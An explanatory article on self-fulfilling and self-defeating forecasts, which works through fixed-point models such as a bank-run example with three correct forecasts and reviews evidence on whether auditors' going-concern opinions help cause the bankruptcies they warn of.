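# When AI risk assessments help cause the outcomes they predict

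## How a forecast can change what it forecasts

A going-concern opinion is an auditor's published statement of substantial doubt that a company will survive the coming year. Company accounts normally assume that the business will continue. In the United States, *AS 2415*, a standard from the board that oversees audits of listed companies (the PCAOB), requires auditors to test that assumption. They look ahead no more than one year past the date of the accounts, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Going Concern Management and Auditor Responsibilities* (2020). A listed company that receives a going-concern opinion must disclose it in its annual filings, where lenders and customers can read it.

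Companies that receive a warning from their auditor go bankrupt much more often than companies that don't. There are two possible explanations, and both can apply to the same company. Auditors see confidential documents and know the company at first hand, so they may have spotted trouble that outsiders could not see. Papakostas, Hahn and colleagues (2021) call this knowledge the auditor's private information in *Do forecasts of bankruptcy cause bankruptcy?* But a lender who reads the warning may also cancel a credit line or charge more for it, and the company may then fail because of the warning. This part of the link between warnings and bankruptcies is the inducement effect. A bankruptcy filing doesn't show whether the auditor foresaw the failure, helped cause it, or both.

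### Baseline risk, response functions and fixed points

The baseline risk, written b below, is the probability that the event would happen if nobody released a forecast. A forecast is self-fulfilling if releasing it makes the predicted outcome more likely, and self-defeating if releasing it makes that outcome less likely. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an everyday example of each. A video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip and displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. A traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, so drivers switch to it and the road fills up. Researchers call both predictions performative, meaning that their release changes the probability of what they predict.

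A forecast can make its outcome more or less likely, depending on how people respond to each other. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) divides people into "trackers", who do what they expect most others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. For example, depositors in a bank run are trackers, while drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits.

A response function takes the published forecast p and returns f(p), the true probability of the event once that forecast is out. If nobody reacts, f(p) equals b whatever the forecaster publishes. A forecast is a fixed point if it is still correct after people have read it and acted on it, so that f(p) = p. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses fixed points as its standard of honesty, because a reader who sees "30%" learns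 very little about the actual risk if p may be far from f(p).

Two small models from *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) show how this works. In the one called drift, the probability moves part of the way from the baseline towards the forecast:

f(p) = αp + (1 − α)b, with α between 0 and 1.

If the baseline risk is 20% and α = 0.5, publishing a forecast of 60% raises the risk to 40%. The forecast is self-fulfilling but still 20 points too high. Unless α is 1, only a forecast equal to the baseline will be correct.

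The other model, reversion, suits an election in which a prediction of near-certain victory keeps the favourite's own voters at home. Extreme forecasts pull the probability back towards one half:

f(p) = 0.5ψ + (1 − ψ)b, where ψ = 4(p − 0.5)².

Suppose a candidate has a 90% chance of winning if no forecast is published. Publishing a forecast of 90% lowers that chance to about 64%, while publishing 78% lowers it to 78%. To be accurate, the pollster therefore has to publish a forecast 12 points lower than the one that would have been accurate if kept private.

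Oesterheld and colleagues also call a fixed point "self-fulfilling", but the two ideas are best kept separate. In the drift model, the 60% forecast raised the risk but was not correct. A forecast that nobody reads can be correct even though it has no effect on the outcome.

### A bank run with three correct forecasts

Each of those models, with the numbers above, has a single correct answer. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a case with three. A newspaper's AI system publishes the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money. The response function is

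f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A fixed point needs f(p) − p = 0, so the product of the three brackets has to vanish. That happens at 10%, 60% and 90% and nowhere else. Some values of the function:

| Published forecast | Probability of a run after publication |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 24.6% |
| 50% | 47.6% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 71.8% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 94.6% |

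The newspaper's forecast can change the risk even when the bank's finances stay the same. If it prints 10%, most depositors stay calm and the risk is 10%, but if it prints 90%, enough of them rush to withdraw their money that the risk becomes 90%.

The 60% forecast is also correct, but it is unstable. Suppose the newspaper updated its figure daily, each time printing the probability that the previous day's figure produced. If it started at 50%, it would print 47.6%, then 44.6%, then 41.0%, and keep falling towards 10%. If it started at 70%, it would print 71.8%, then 73.8%, and keep rising towards 90%. Near 60% the function's slope is 1.225, so a one-point error in one forecast becomes an error of about 1.2 points in the next, and keeps growing. The slope is 0.4 near 10% and 0.64 near 90%, so errors there shrink.

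A slope above 1 means that the public's reaction amplifies the forecast. In a bank run, for example, one depositor believes the bank is insolvent and withdraws. A second sees the withdrawal, becomes more inclined to believe the same, and also withdraws, which gives a third depositor two withdrawals as evidence (Biggs 2011, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*). In the newspaper example, the slope exceeds 1 for forecasts between 30% and about 77%. If the slope stayed below some limit less than 1 everywhere, as it does in the drift model whenever α is less than 1, Banach's fixed-point theorem would guarantee exactly one fixed point, and there would be no need to choose among several.

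The question does arise here, and more evidence will not settle it. Everything that anyone could learn about the bank's loans, its depositors and the newspaper's readership is already in f, and three forecasts are still correct: 10%, 60% and 90%. Publishing the baseline does not help either. The formula does not specify one, but if it were 20%, printing 20% would produce a risk of 15.8%, so the baseline would not be a correct public forecast. If the newspaper keeps updating its figure, instability is a reason to avoid 60%. For a single announcement, 60% is as correct as the others, and ruling it out would still leave both 10% and 90%.

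*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a founder asks an AI system how likely her start-up is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer. Announcing either 10% or 90% would make that forecast true, and so would announcing 80%, though only precariously. Heitzig concludes that choosing among such answers is an act, made on grounds not given in the question. That seems right. Almost anyone would want the newspaper to print 10%, and Oesterheld and colleagues agree that a forecaster should prefer good fixed points to bad ones, but this is a preference about what happens to the bank, and a forecaster who applies it is steering the outcome. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy may also prefer one of the three forecasts, since they can earn different scores.

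### Can a public forecast be right at all?

Economists argued about this long before anyone proposed using machines to forecast. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, published a book arguing that economic forecasting was impossible in principle. He wrote that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (translation quoted in Friedman, *Fortune Tellers*, 2014). Morgenstern compared the forecaster to Sherlock Holmes pursuing Professor Moriarty. Each man tries to guess what the other will do, knowing that the other is guessing too, and the chain of guesses never ends.

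Morgenstern worried mostly about forecasts that defeat themselves. The sociologist Robert Merton named the opposite case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He illustrated it with a parable about the Last National Bank, which was sound in 1932 until a rumour of insolvency led its depositors to try to withdraw their money. The bank could have met its obligations for years, but it failed because it could not pay everyone at once. Merton contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. In a footnote, he also named the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that it fails to come true, but he did not pursue the idea there.

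Merton required a self-fulfilling prophecy to begin as a false belief. That condition is hard to apply to probabilities, and to companies that were already in some trouble when the warning came. Biggs instead asks whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. Depositors' distrust helped cause a bank's failure if the bank would have survived with their trust, but only reflected the bank's condition if it would have collapsed anyway. Going-concern warnings raise the same question, and Biggs acknowledges that it is hard to answer because banks also fail through plain insolvency.

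Two papers replied to Morgenstern in 1954. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, dealt with market prices. Herbert Simon's paper dealt with election forecasts, which can create a bandwagon for the leader or sympathy for the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which change nothing because the forecaster doesn't share them. All three economists asked whether a public prediction could alter events and still come true. They concluded that a correct public prediction always exists if the outcome stays within bounds and responds continuously to the forecast, with no sudden jumps.

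The general proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but for a single probability Hardt and Mendler-Dünner reduce it to a drawing. The drawing is a square with the forecast along the bottom, the resulting probability up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. A forecast of 0% produces a probability of at least 0%, so the response curve starts on or above the diagonal. A forecast of 100% produces a probability of at most 100%, so the curve ends on or below it. If the curve is continuous, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast is correct wherever it does. The newspaper's curve starts 8.1 points above the diagonal, ends 5.4 points below it, and crosses it three times. The theorem doesn't determine which crossing to use.

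This answers Morgenstern's claim of impossibility but gives a forecaster little practical guidance. Palacio-Vera points out that finding the correct public prediction requires knowing the response function, including how far the public will believe the announcement, and a forecaster may never know that. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that when people face uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the prediction draws on a very narrow class of data.

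The other weak point is the assumption of continuity. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some later critics, including Henshel, thought this assumption so unlike real social behaviour that the 1954 result would rarely apply. The assumption fails, for example, if a central bank lends only to banks whose published risk of a run is 50% or more. Suppose a bank's actual risk is 10% with a loan and 70% without one. Any forecast below 50% is then too low and any forecast of 50% or more is too high, so no published forecast can be correct.

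*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) avoids this problem by letting the forecaster randomise. In the central bank example, the forecaster could publish 50% one time in three and 49.9% the rest of the time. The risk is 10% after the first forecast and 70% after the second, so the average forecast and the average risk are both about 50%. Perdomo proves that a learning algorithm can find forecasts that match outcomes on average, across a set of statistical tests, however abruptly people respond. The algorithm learns by publishing forecasts and observing the results, so it does not need to know the response function beforehand. Matching outcomes on average is a weaker standard of accuracy, since each individual forecast in the example is wrong by at least 20 percentage points. Perdomo also shows that forecasts can pass every such test and still explain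 none of the variation in outcomes.

### Accuracy, influence and harm

Much of the confusion about self-fulfilling forecasts comes from treating three questions as one. Whether the forecast was accurate depends on the gap between p and f(p). Whether it changed the outcome depends on the gap between f(p) and the baseline b. Whether the change was bad can't be determined from probabilities. The following cases use invented numbers to show that the answers can combine in many ways.

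| Case | Baseline risk | Forecast | Risk after release | Accurate? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm about a sound bank | 5% | 90% | 90% | Yes | Harmful |
| Warning that brings a rescue | 70% | 70% | 10% | No | Helpful |
| Warning that nobody heeds | 70% | 70% | 70% | Yes | None |
| Reassurance that calms depositors | 20% | 10% | 10% | Yes | Helpful |

A forecast that raises the risk of failure is not necessarily harmful on balance. If a company is losing its creditors' money every month, a warning that makes it fail sooner may leave them with more of that money. The company's staff may be worse off, because they would lose their jobs sooner.

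A track record shows whether forecasts matched outcomes, but not whether they helped cause them. Suppose warnings prompt rescues that save nine out of every ten banks warned. A critic can count those nine as false alarms. If false alarms about sound banks are followed by failure nine times out of ten, the forecaster's record looks superb. Merton wrote that the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof of having been right from the start. Perdomo makes the same point about statistical predictors, which can shape outcomes so thoroughly that anyone checking forecasts against results would think they were just very good at predicting.

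An auditor's going-concern opinion, which warns that a company may fail, could help prevent that failure. *There's No Place Like Home* cites older studies in which only about 10% of companies with such an opinion filed for bankruptcy within a year, and it counts the other 90% as errors. Some of those companies were probably never in much danger, but others may have survived because the warning frightened their owners into finding new money. The paper's count doesn't distinguish the two groups. Doing so would require knowing how likely each company was to fail without the warning, which nobody can observe once the auditor has issued it.

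## What an auditor's going-concern warning sets in motion

Auditors either include a going-concern warning in their report or leave it out. They do not publish a probability that the company will fail, and under the American standard the auditor "is not responsible for predicting future conditions or events". Lenders, rating agencies and shareholders still read the warning as news about the company's chances of survival, and their reactions can affect those chances.

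### Who judges, and how far ahead

The auditor of a listed American company starts with evidence found during the normal audit, such as repeated losses, a loan default or the departure of a main customer. If this evidence raises substantial doubt about the company's survival, the auditor asks managers how they plan to respond, for example by selling assets, borrowing, cutting spending or raising equity, and judges whether the plans are likely to work. If substantial doubt remains, the auditor must say so in a separate paragraph of the report that uses the words "substantial doubt". The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does not allow conditional wording, such as saying there will be doubt unless the company finds new funding. Its standard does not define "substantial doubt" as a percentage probability.

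The UK and Malaysia, among other countries, base their going-concern rules on an international standard, ISA 570. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2025) revised it in response to corporate failures that had raised questions about auditors' work. The FRC (2026), which regulates auditors in the UK, followed with a British version. Both versions apply to financial periods starting on or after 15 December 2026, so for companies that report by calendar year, they will first apply to the audit of the 2027 accounts.

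ISA 570 requires auditors to judge whether a "material uncertainty" exists. In the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of *International Standard on Auditing 570 (Revised 2024), Going Concern* (2025), this means that the threats to a company are likely and serious enough that it may be unable to pay its debts and stay in business, unless management's plans offset them. The revised standard also requires a going-concern section in nearly every audit report. Auditors who find no material uncertainty must now say so and add that their conclusion is not a guarantee. A bank that used to infer from silence that the auditor was satisfied will now have an explicit statement, which may also influence its lending. The change will be small in the UK because, according to the FRC, the British standard already contained most of the new requirements.

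The American and international standards cover different periods. Suppose a company's accounts run to 31 December 2027 and its directors approve them on 15 March 2028. The American auditor's period ends no later than 31 December 2028. Under the revised ISA 570, the auditor must ask for an assessment that reaches at least to 15 March 2029. A large loan due in February 2029 would fall within only the international period. The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* lists closer alignment with ISA 570 as a possibility, but in November 2026 the board's staff were still developing a project plan.

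A 2014 change to American accounting rules, ASU 2014-15, was meant to define management's own responsibility, alongside the auditor's, for evaluating substantial doubt and disclosing it in the notes to the accounts, according to the accounting firm Marcum (2014). Managers must look further ahead than the minimum in the auditing rules, according to *Going‐Concern Reporting Now an Accounting Requirement*. They need not disclose anything unless conditions raise substantial doubt. If conditions do, managers must make disclosures even when they have concluded that their plans remove the doubt, as Moss Adams' *An Overview of Key Considerations When Adopting the FASB's Going Concern ASU* explains. The auditor's own test stayed in place, as Orenstein reported in *PCAOB Leaves No Doubt About Going Concern*.

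The managers' duty also covers interim accounts, so a lender may learn of the trouble from a quarterly note months before the auditor reports. In the annual filing, the managers' note and the auditor's paragraph appear together. Either way, it is hard to tell which one a lender reacted to.

### How lenders, suppliers and investors react

Under some loan agreements, a borrower breaches the contract if its auditor issues a going-concern warning. The breach can entitle the lender to demand early repayment. *Audit Report Restrictions in Debt Covenants* (Menon and Williams, 2016) examines this type of loan condition, known as a covenant.

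Suppose a distributor has a $50 million loan with such a covenant and buys $5 million of stock a month on 30 days' credit. If its auditor issues a warning, the lender may ask for the $50 million, which the company can't raise at short notice. Suppliers may also insist on cash on delivery, so for a month the distributor would have to pay for both new stock and the previous month's stock, which takes an extra $5 million. A company with enough cash for another year of slow decline could run out within weeks.

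The evidence is best for interest rates on new loans. *The information role of audit opinions in debt contracting* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2016) compared loans taken out in the year after a clean audit report with loans taken out in the year after a modified one. "Modified" is a broad category that includes reports merely noting a change of accounting method. Interest rates were 0.17 percentage points higher on average after modified reports. After going-concern opinions, they were 1.07 percentage points higher, according to a summary from HKUST (2018), a Hong Kong university. On a $50 million loan, that difference is $535,000 a year.

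After modified reports, loans were also smaller and lenders were more likely to require collateral. Loans had 3.8% fewer financial covenants, which depend on accounting figures, and 4.2% more general covenants, which usually list events that oblige the borrower to pay down the loan. That makes sense if lenders trust a company's accounts less once its auditor has expressed concern. The study could only examine loans that lenders made, not companies that could not borrow at all, so the 107 basis points probably understate how much harder borrowing was after a warning. But some of the difference may reflect trouble that lenders could see for themselves.

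A warning's effect on suppliers and customers is easier to describe than to measure. The danger signs listed in AS 2415 and ISA 570 include suppliers refusing credit, lenders withdrawing support, the loss of a major customer and a sharp fall in the share price. Auditors treat these as reasons for doubt, but each could also be a reaction to a warning. If suppliers cut off credit after a warning, the auditor may count this as new evidence against the company in the following year's audit. AS 2415 also directs auditors to check whether a struggling company will be able to borrow, but it includes no instruction to consider how the warning might affect the lender's decision.

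Credit ratings and warnings can reinforce each other in a similar way. Feldmann and Read (2013), in *Going‐concern audit opinions for bankrupt companies*, studied whether ratings influence auditors' opinions, using American companies that went bankrupt between January 2000 and June 2009. *The Going Concern Opinion and the Adverse Credit Rating* covers influence in both directions. Auditors were more likely to issue a warning when a company's rating had fallen. In the month after a warning, Standard & Poor's cut its rating 68% of the time and Moody's 24% of the time. All of these companies later filed for bankruptcy, so many of the downgrades might have happened without the warnings. The difference between the agencies suggests that a warning doesn't automatically lead to a downgrade, though Moody's may have cut some of its ratings earlier.

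Large investors often act before the auditor does. In *Anticipation and Reaction to Going Concern Modified Audit Opinions by Sophisticated Investors*, Geiger and Kumas (2018) used trading records to show that American institutions such as fund managers sold more of a company's shares than they bought from about six months before its first warning until three months after it. These investors had evidently spotted the trouble themselves, and the published warning can't have caused the early selling. But the auditor's report still seems to have added to the selling. Companies whose auditors gave more severe reasons for doubt saw heavier selling than other warned companies, but only after publication.

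Selling shares takes no cash out of a company, but it can lower the share price. The company must then issue more shares to raise the same amount of money, at a time when it may have few other sources. Geiger and Kumas review earlier work which found that share prices fall when a first warning comes as a surprise. The fall was larger when the auditor cited difficulty in obtaining finance, the problem that a warning is most likely to worsen.

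### Rescue

A lender entitled to call in a loan can instead waive the breach, and may well do so if a working company would repay more than a bankrupt one. A warning may also persuade managers to sell a division they had hoped to keep, or shareholders to put in more money.

Some of this pressure comes before the auditor publishes anything. Managers have to show the auditor a plan that is likely to work, and if it relies on money from an owner or another outside party, ISA 570 requires the auditor to obtain evidence that this party is willing and able to pay. A parent company that has been vague about its support may have to commit itself. Geiger and Kumas cite research suggesting that first warnings often result from long negotiations between auditors and managers. If the negotiations produce a credible rescue, the auditor may not need to issue a warning. The company then never appears in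 a study of warned companies, even though the threat of a warning helped save it.

There is much less evidence that a published warning prompts a rescue than that it makes loans more expensive. The loans Chen and colleagues studied show that some companies could still borrow after a warning, but not that the warning prompted anyone to lend. A convincing test would compare the turnaround plans of warned companies with those of equally weak companies that received no warning, but auditors have private information, so it is hard for researchers to establish that the companies were equally weak.

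### What the auditor stands to lose

Under AS 2415, a bankruptcy without a prior warning does not by itself indicate a poor audit, but investors can still sue. Research reviewed by Geiger and Kumas found that auditors reduce their exposure to lawsuits if they issue a warning before a client goes bankrupt. But according to the same review, companies often dismiss an auditor whose warning looks unjustified.

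Losing a client can cost an accounting firm more than the audit fee. *Reward for failure* (Brackley, Jabbour and colleagues, 2024), a report from the Audit Reform Lab at the University of Sheffield, examined the UK's four largest accounting firms, the Big Four, which earn between 75% and 85% of their revenue from work other than auditing. Between 2015 and 2022, regulators' fines for poor audits averaged 0.85% of the firms' profits. The report argues that auditors therefore have more reason to keep clients happy than to challenge them. A firm that misses a client's coming failure may also have to pay damages or settlements in private lawsuits, but the comparison suggests that the regulators' fines were a weak deterrent.

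Auditors may also fear that their warning will cause the client to fail. Matsumura, Subramanyam and Tucker (2003), in *Going-concern judgments*, tested the effect of this possibility in a game between an auditor and a client. The auditor told the client whether the business was forecast to survive and whether the opinion would be clean or a going-concern warning. The client could then switch auditors to try to avoid the warning. The researchers varied the self-fulfilling effect of a warning and the accuracy of the auditor's evidence.

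In the experiment, when warnings could be self-fulfilling, auditors issued fewer of them and clients switched auditors more often, particularly when the evidence was a poor guide to survival. The model had predicted this, but it had also predicted that inaccurate evidence would lead auditors to give more clean opinions. That did not happen, although clients again switched more often. Several participants ignored the model's best strategy and played to avoid losses, to take risks or to beat the other player. The experiment supports the idea that auditors hold back when a warning can do damage. But practising auditors also face regulators and lawsuits, so the size of the effect in a game is a poor guide to its size in practice.

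Asking auditors directly whether they hold back warnings to protect clients would probably find less holding back than there is. An American auditor who still has substantial doubt after reviewing management's plans must report it, so accountants who said they had kept quiet to protect a client would be admitting that they broke the rules. For an undergraduate thesis, *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy's Effect on an Auditor's Issuance of a GCO*, Stone (2011) designed a questionnaire on this point for accountants in Illinois and auditing students.

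If auditors do withhold warnings, they presumably do so most often where they expect a warning to do the most damage. The companies that receive warnings would then be those best able to withstand one and those the auditor expects to fail anyway. Both groups would make warnings look less harmful than they would have been for the companies whose auditors withheld them.

### How often warnings are wrong

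The bankruptcy rate was somewhat higher in a more recent sample than the 10% or so in the older studies. *Are going-concern issues disclosed in audit reports associated with subsequent bankruptcy?* (2020) followed 2,921 American companies that received a first warning between 1999 and 2015, and 16.8% of them entered bankruptcy within a year. Some of the others may have failed later, or closed without a bankruptcy filing.

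The 16.8% failure rate among companies that received warnings cannot show whether auditors warn too readily, because the standard doesn't say what percentage risk counts as "substantial doubt." If it means a risk of about one in six, accurate warnings would produce that failure rate. Counting the other 83% as errors treats each warning as a prediction that the company will fail.

The warnings can have raised the average one-year risk of bankruptcy by at most 16.8 percentage points, and only if they caused all 491 bankruptcies. Some of those companies would surely have gone bankrupt anyway, so the true inducement effect must be smaller.

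Failures that came without a warning need a different sample. The often-quoted claim that British auditors gave no warning before three out of four major corporate collapses comes from Brackley and colleagues. They took the 250 largest publicly traded companies, by revenue, that entered liquidation between 2010 and 2022, and read the auditor's report on each company's last audited accounts. About a quarter of the reports contained a going-concern warning or a modified opinion. The share was higher where the accounts already looked bad:

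| Condition of the company in its last accounts | Companies | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Debts greater than assets | 66 | 26 (39%) |
| Debts greater than assets, and a loss for the year | 39 | 20 (51%) |

The second row is more damaging for auditors because it shows that about half of the companies that were both losing money and insolvent on paper still received no warning. However, 60% of the 250 companies had not reported a loss in their last accounts, and some may have deteriorated after the auditor signed. Among the Big Four, warning rates ranged from 38% at KPMG to 20% at EY, and the rate for other auditors was 17%. Brackley and colleagues caution that KPMG and Deloitte had weaker companies among their clients, which would lead to more warnings. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, objected that the report neglected the role of company directors and the government's decision to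 drop planned reforms, but these objections are about blame for the collapses and don't dispute how many came without a warning.

The American and British figures cannot be combined into one measure of accuracy. The American sample contains only warned companies, so it has no missed failures, and the British sample contains only failed companies, so it has no false alarms. Auditors could avoid every missed failure by warning every company, but they would then raise an enormous number of false alarms.

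Brackley and colleagues argue that the threshold for a warning should be low, because it is better to warn about a company that survives than to miss one that fails. Ten companies in their sample declared dividends in their last accounts despite making a loss, and warnings might have kept that money in the companies for their creditors. But this argument holds only if an unnecessary warning does little harm to a healthy company. If warnings themselves cause bankruptcies, a lower threshold would cause some companies to fail that would otherwise have survived.

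## Whether going-concern warnings cause bankruptcies

How readily auditors should warn depends on how many companies fail because of a warning. Papakostas and colleagues collected 20,773 firm-years, each covering one publicly traded American company for one year. Auditors issued going-concern warnings in 1,535 of them. Bankruptcy followed 522 of the firm-years, including 282 with a warning. The raw bankruptcy rate was therefore 18.4% after a warning and about 1.2% without one, a ratio of almost 15 to 1.

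Researchers can adjust for the part of the gap that reflects trouble visible in the public accounts, but not for the part that reflects private information. Suppose two distributors publish identical accounts, but the auditor of one sees a confidential letter in which that distributor's biggest customer ends its contract. That auditor issues a warning and the distributor goes bankrupt, while the other distributor gets a clean report and survives. To a researcher who has only the accounts, the warning looks like the cause of the bankruptcy, but the lost customer may have caused both, which would make it a confounder.

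Among companies with similar accounts, those that receive going-concern warnings would fail more often even if no lender ever read an audit report, because auditors know things that the accounts don't show. The data can't separate this difference from any effect of the warnings themselves.

### Why the usual methods fall short

A randomised trial would separate the effect of a warning from the effect of the problems the auditor knew about. If warnings were assigned at random, companies with and without them would have equally serious problems on average, so any difference in failures would come from the warnings. No regulator could allow such a trial, because auditors would have to issue warnings they didn't believe and withhold some that they did.

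Most researchers use matching instead. They pair each warned company with an unwarned one of similar size, debt and profitability, or adjust for the same characteristics with a regression. This works only if they can observe everything that influenced both the warning and the bankruptcy. The two distributors would match perfectly on these characteristics, but the comparison would still miss the departing customer. Closer matching doesn't solve this, because the more alike two companies look from outside, the more likely it is that an auditor who warned only one of them knew something outsiders didn't.

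An instrument is a factor that changes the chance of a warning but has no other connection with bankruptcy. Papakostas and colleagues doubt that a valid instrument exists, because companies choose their own auditors. Auditor strictness seems a natural candidate, since a strict auditor would warn some companies that a lenient one would pass, but a company with something to hide may avoid strict auditors. The clients of strict and lenient auditors would then differ before anyone issued a warning.

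Researchers can sometimes estimate an effect by comparing cases just above and below a cut-off. If auditors had to warn every company whose published risk score passed 20, for example, companies scoring 19 and 21 would be nearly identical except for the warning. But auditing standards attach no number to "substantial doubt", so researchers have no cut-off to use.

### Comparisons of warned and unwarned companies

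*Going-Concern Opinions, Auditor Switching, and the Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Effect* (Vanstraelen, 2003) found that warnings significantly increased the probability of bankruptcy in Belgium. Belgian companies must hire auditors for three-year terms, so a threat to switch auditors is most credible in the third year. Clients that received a warning that year were four times as likely to switch at the end of the term as those that received one earlier. If auditors respond by giving third-year warnings only to the weakest companies, companies with such warnings will fail more often even if the warnings have no effect.

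*Going concern modifications and the self-fulfilling prophecy* (Gleason, Nagle and colleagues, 2022) compared American companies that received a warning with companies at similar risk of distress that received none. The researchers related bankruptcies to the previous year's warnings and other signs of trouble using logistic regression, which estimates how each factor shifts the odds of an event. Companies with a warning went bankrupt more often, which the researchers interpreted as a self-fulfilling effect. The gap was wider around 2002, when corporate scandals led Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but not during the financial crisis of 2007–08.

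That pattern fits either explanation. A warning might do the most damage when banks are short of money, as they were in 2007–08, but it would have made little difference if banks were refusing weak borrowers anyway. The wider gap in 2002 may reflect better auditing. Auditors under new scrutiny had reason to investigate more thoroughly, which would have made their warnings more accurate without making them more harmful.

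The timing of failures does not show whether warnings cause them or only predict them, either. In *The auditor's going-concern disclosure as a self-fulfilling prophecy*, Louwers and colleagues (1999) studied 231 first-time warnings using discrete-time survival analysis, which estimates the chance that a company still in business at the start of each year will fail during it. The risk of failure was highest in the first year after the warning, as one would expect if warnings frighten lenders. But auditors are asked about the coming year, so if they predicted well, failures would peak in the first year even if their warnings had no effect.

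Two other studies found no effect. In one, *Ethical Behaviour in the U.K. Audit Profession*, Citron and Taffler (2001) examined distressed British companies whose audit reports appeared between 1986 and 1993. Companies with a warning were no more likely to fail than those without one, and three out of four warnings were not followed by failure before the next accounts. They concluded that financial distress drove both the warnings and the failures. They suggested that auditors still believe that warnings can cause failures partly because the belief gives them a way out of conflicts with managers, who want a clean report.

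Carey, Geiger and O'Connell (2008), in *Costs Associated With Going-Concern-Modified Audit Opinions*, matched every Australian company that received a first going-concern warning between 1994 and 1997 with distressed companies that had clean reports. They found no evidence that a warning made failure more likely. It did make companies more likely to change auditor, and auditors who issued first warnings lost a larger share of their fees than those who issued clean reports to similar clients.

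It is surprising that the British and Australian studies found no gap in failure rates. If the auditors had any useful private information, the companies they warned about should have failed more often than the others even if the warnings had no effect. One explanation is that the auditors knew nothing useful beyond the public signs of distress and their warnings did no harm. Another is that something offset the expected gap, such as warnings that prompted rescues. The studies may also have been too small to detect a gap. If warnings raised the failure rate from 10% to 15%, researchers would need almost 700 companies in each group for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With 100 in each group, chance alone would often produce a five-point gap.

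Studies that found an effect may have picked up what auditors already knew about the companies, rather than the effect of the warnings themselves. Studies that found none may have missed a real effect, or the warnings may have pushed some companies into bankruptcy while helping to save others, leaving no net change. Counting the studies on each side would therefore not show whether warnings cause bankruptcies.

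### Why predictive value does not settle it

Related studies test whether a warning improves a bankruptcy forecast that already uses public information. *Financial regulation and bankruptcy prediction* (2025) used American data from 1992 to 2018. Its forecast already included accounting and market indicators, the number of stock analysts following the company, how much they disagreed, and how biased and inaccurate their earnings forecasts were. After accounting for these factors, a warning was associated with a 20% to 56% higher probability of bankruptcy, and adding warnings raised the model's explanatory power by 12% to 18%.

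This is useful to a lender deciding whether to trust an auditor's opinion, but it doesn't show how much of the association the warning itself caused. Suppose an auditor who knows nothing issues warnings by tossing a coin, in a country where every bank cancels the credit of any company with a warning. The warnings would predict bankruptcy very well, and they would add a great deal to a model built from accounts and analysts' forecasts, because those sources contain no information about the coin toss. *Do going concern opinions provide incremental information to predict corporate defaults?* (Gutierrez, Krupa and colleagues, 2020) also measures the predictive power that warnings add to a default model, using data from 1996 to 2015, but this kind of test leaves the same question open.

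The size of the association still helps in estimating the inducement effect. A company with a 2% risk based on public information would have a risk of between 2.4% and 3.1% once its auditor had issued a warning. If private information accounts for some of that increase, the inducement effect must be smaller than the increase. It could be larger only if another factor masks it, for instance if auditors withhold warnings from the companies that a warning would hurt most.

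### Assuming an amount of private information

Papakostas and colleagues used a sensitivity analysis. They assumed a certain amount of private information instead of trying to remove it from the comparison, calculated what effect the warnings must have had if that assumption was right, and then repeated the calculation with other amounts.

In their model, a hidden variable U represents everything the auditor knows about the company's prospects that nobody could infer from public information. A high U is bad news. For a company with public characteristics x, the model has three probabilities:

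P(warning) = Φ(g(x) + U)

P(bankruptcy if warned) = Φ(b₁(x) + U)

P(bankruptcy if not warned) = Φ(b₀(x) + U)

Φ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Bad news raises all three probabilities, so auditors tend to warn the companies that would have failed anyway. The gap between b₁ and b₀ is the effect of the warning itself. The researchers calculate a company's risk with a warning by averaging the second probability over all values of U, not only the high values that lead auditors to warn. They average the third probability in the same way to get the risk without a warning. The company's causal risk ratio is the first average divided by the second, so a ratio of 2 means that a warning doubles its risk.

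For each kind of company, the data give three independent numbers: the shares that were warned and went bankrupt, were warned and survived, and went bankrupt without a warning. The model has three unknowns, g, b₁ and b₀, which the researchers can solve for once they fix the standard deviation of U. This standard deviation, here called the spread, measures how much auditors know that outsiders don't. The researchers can't estimate it from the data, because different spreads fit the same numbers equally well.

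The table below uses the raw counts to illustrate this. It applies the three equations as if all the companies looked identical from outside, and it assumes U follows a bell curve. The correlation between a company's tendency to receive a warning and its tendency to go bankrupt equals the spread squared divided by one plus the spread squared.

| Spread of U | Correlation | Risk with a warning | Risk without a warning |
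|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18.4% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 10.3% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 4.0% | 1.9% |
| 1.37 | 0.65 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 1.73 | 0.75 | 1.9% | 3.1% |

Every row matches the actual counts, including the 282 bankruptcies after a warning and the 240 without one. If auditors know nothing that outsiders don't, a warning multiplies the risk of bankruptcy almost fifteenfold. If the spread is 1.37, warnings have no effect, and the auditors' knowledge explains the whole gap. If it is 1.73, warnings prevent bankruptcies, even though companies with a warning fail fifteen times as often as the rest.

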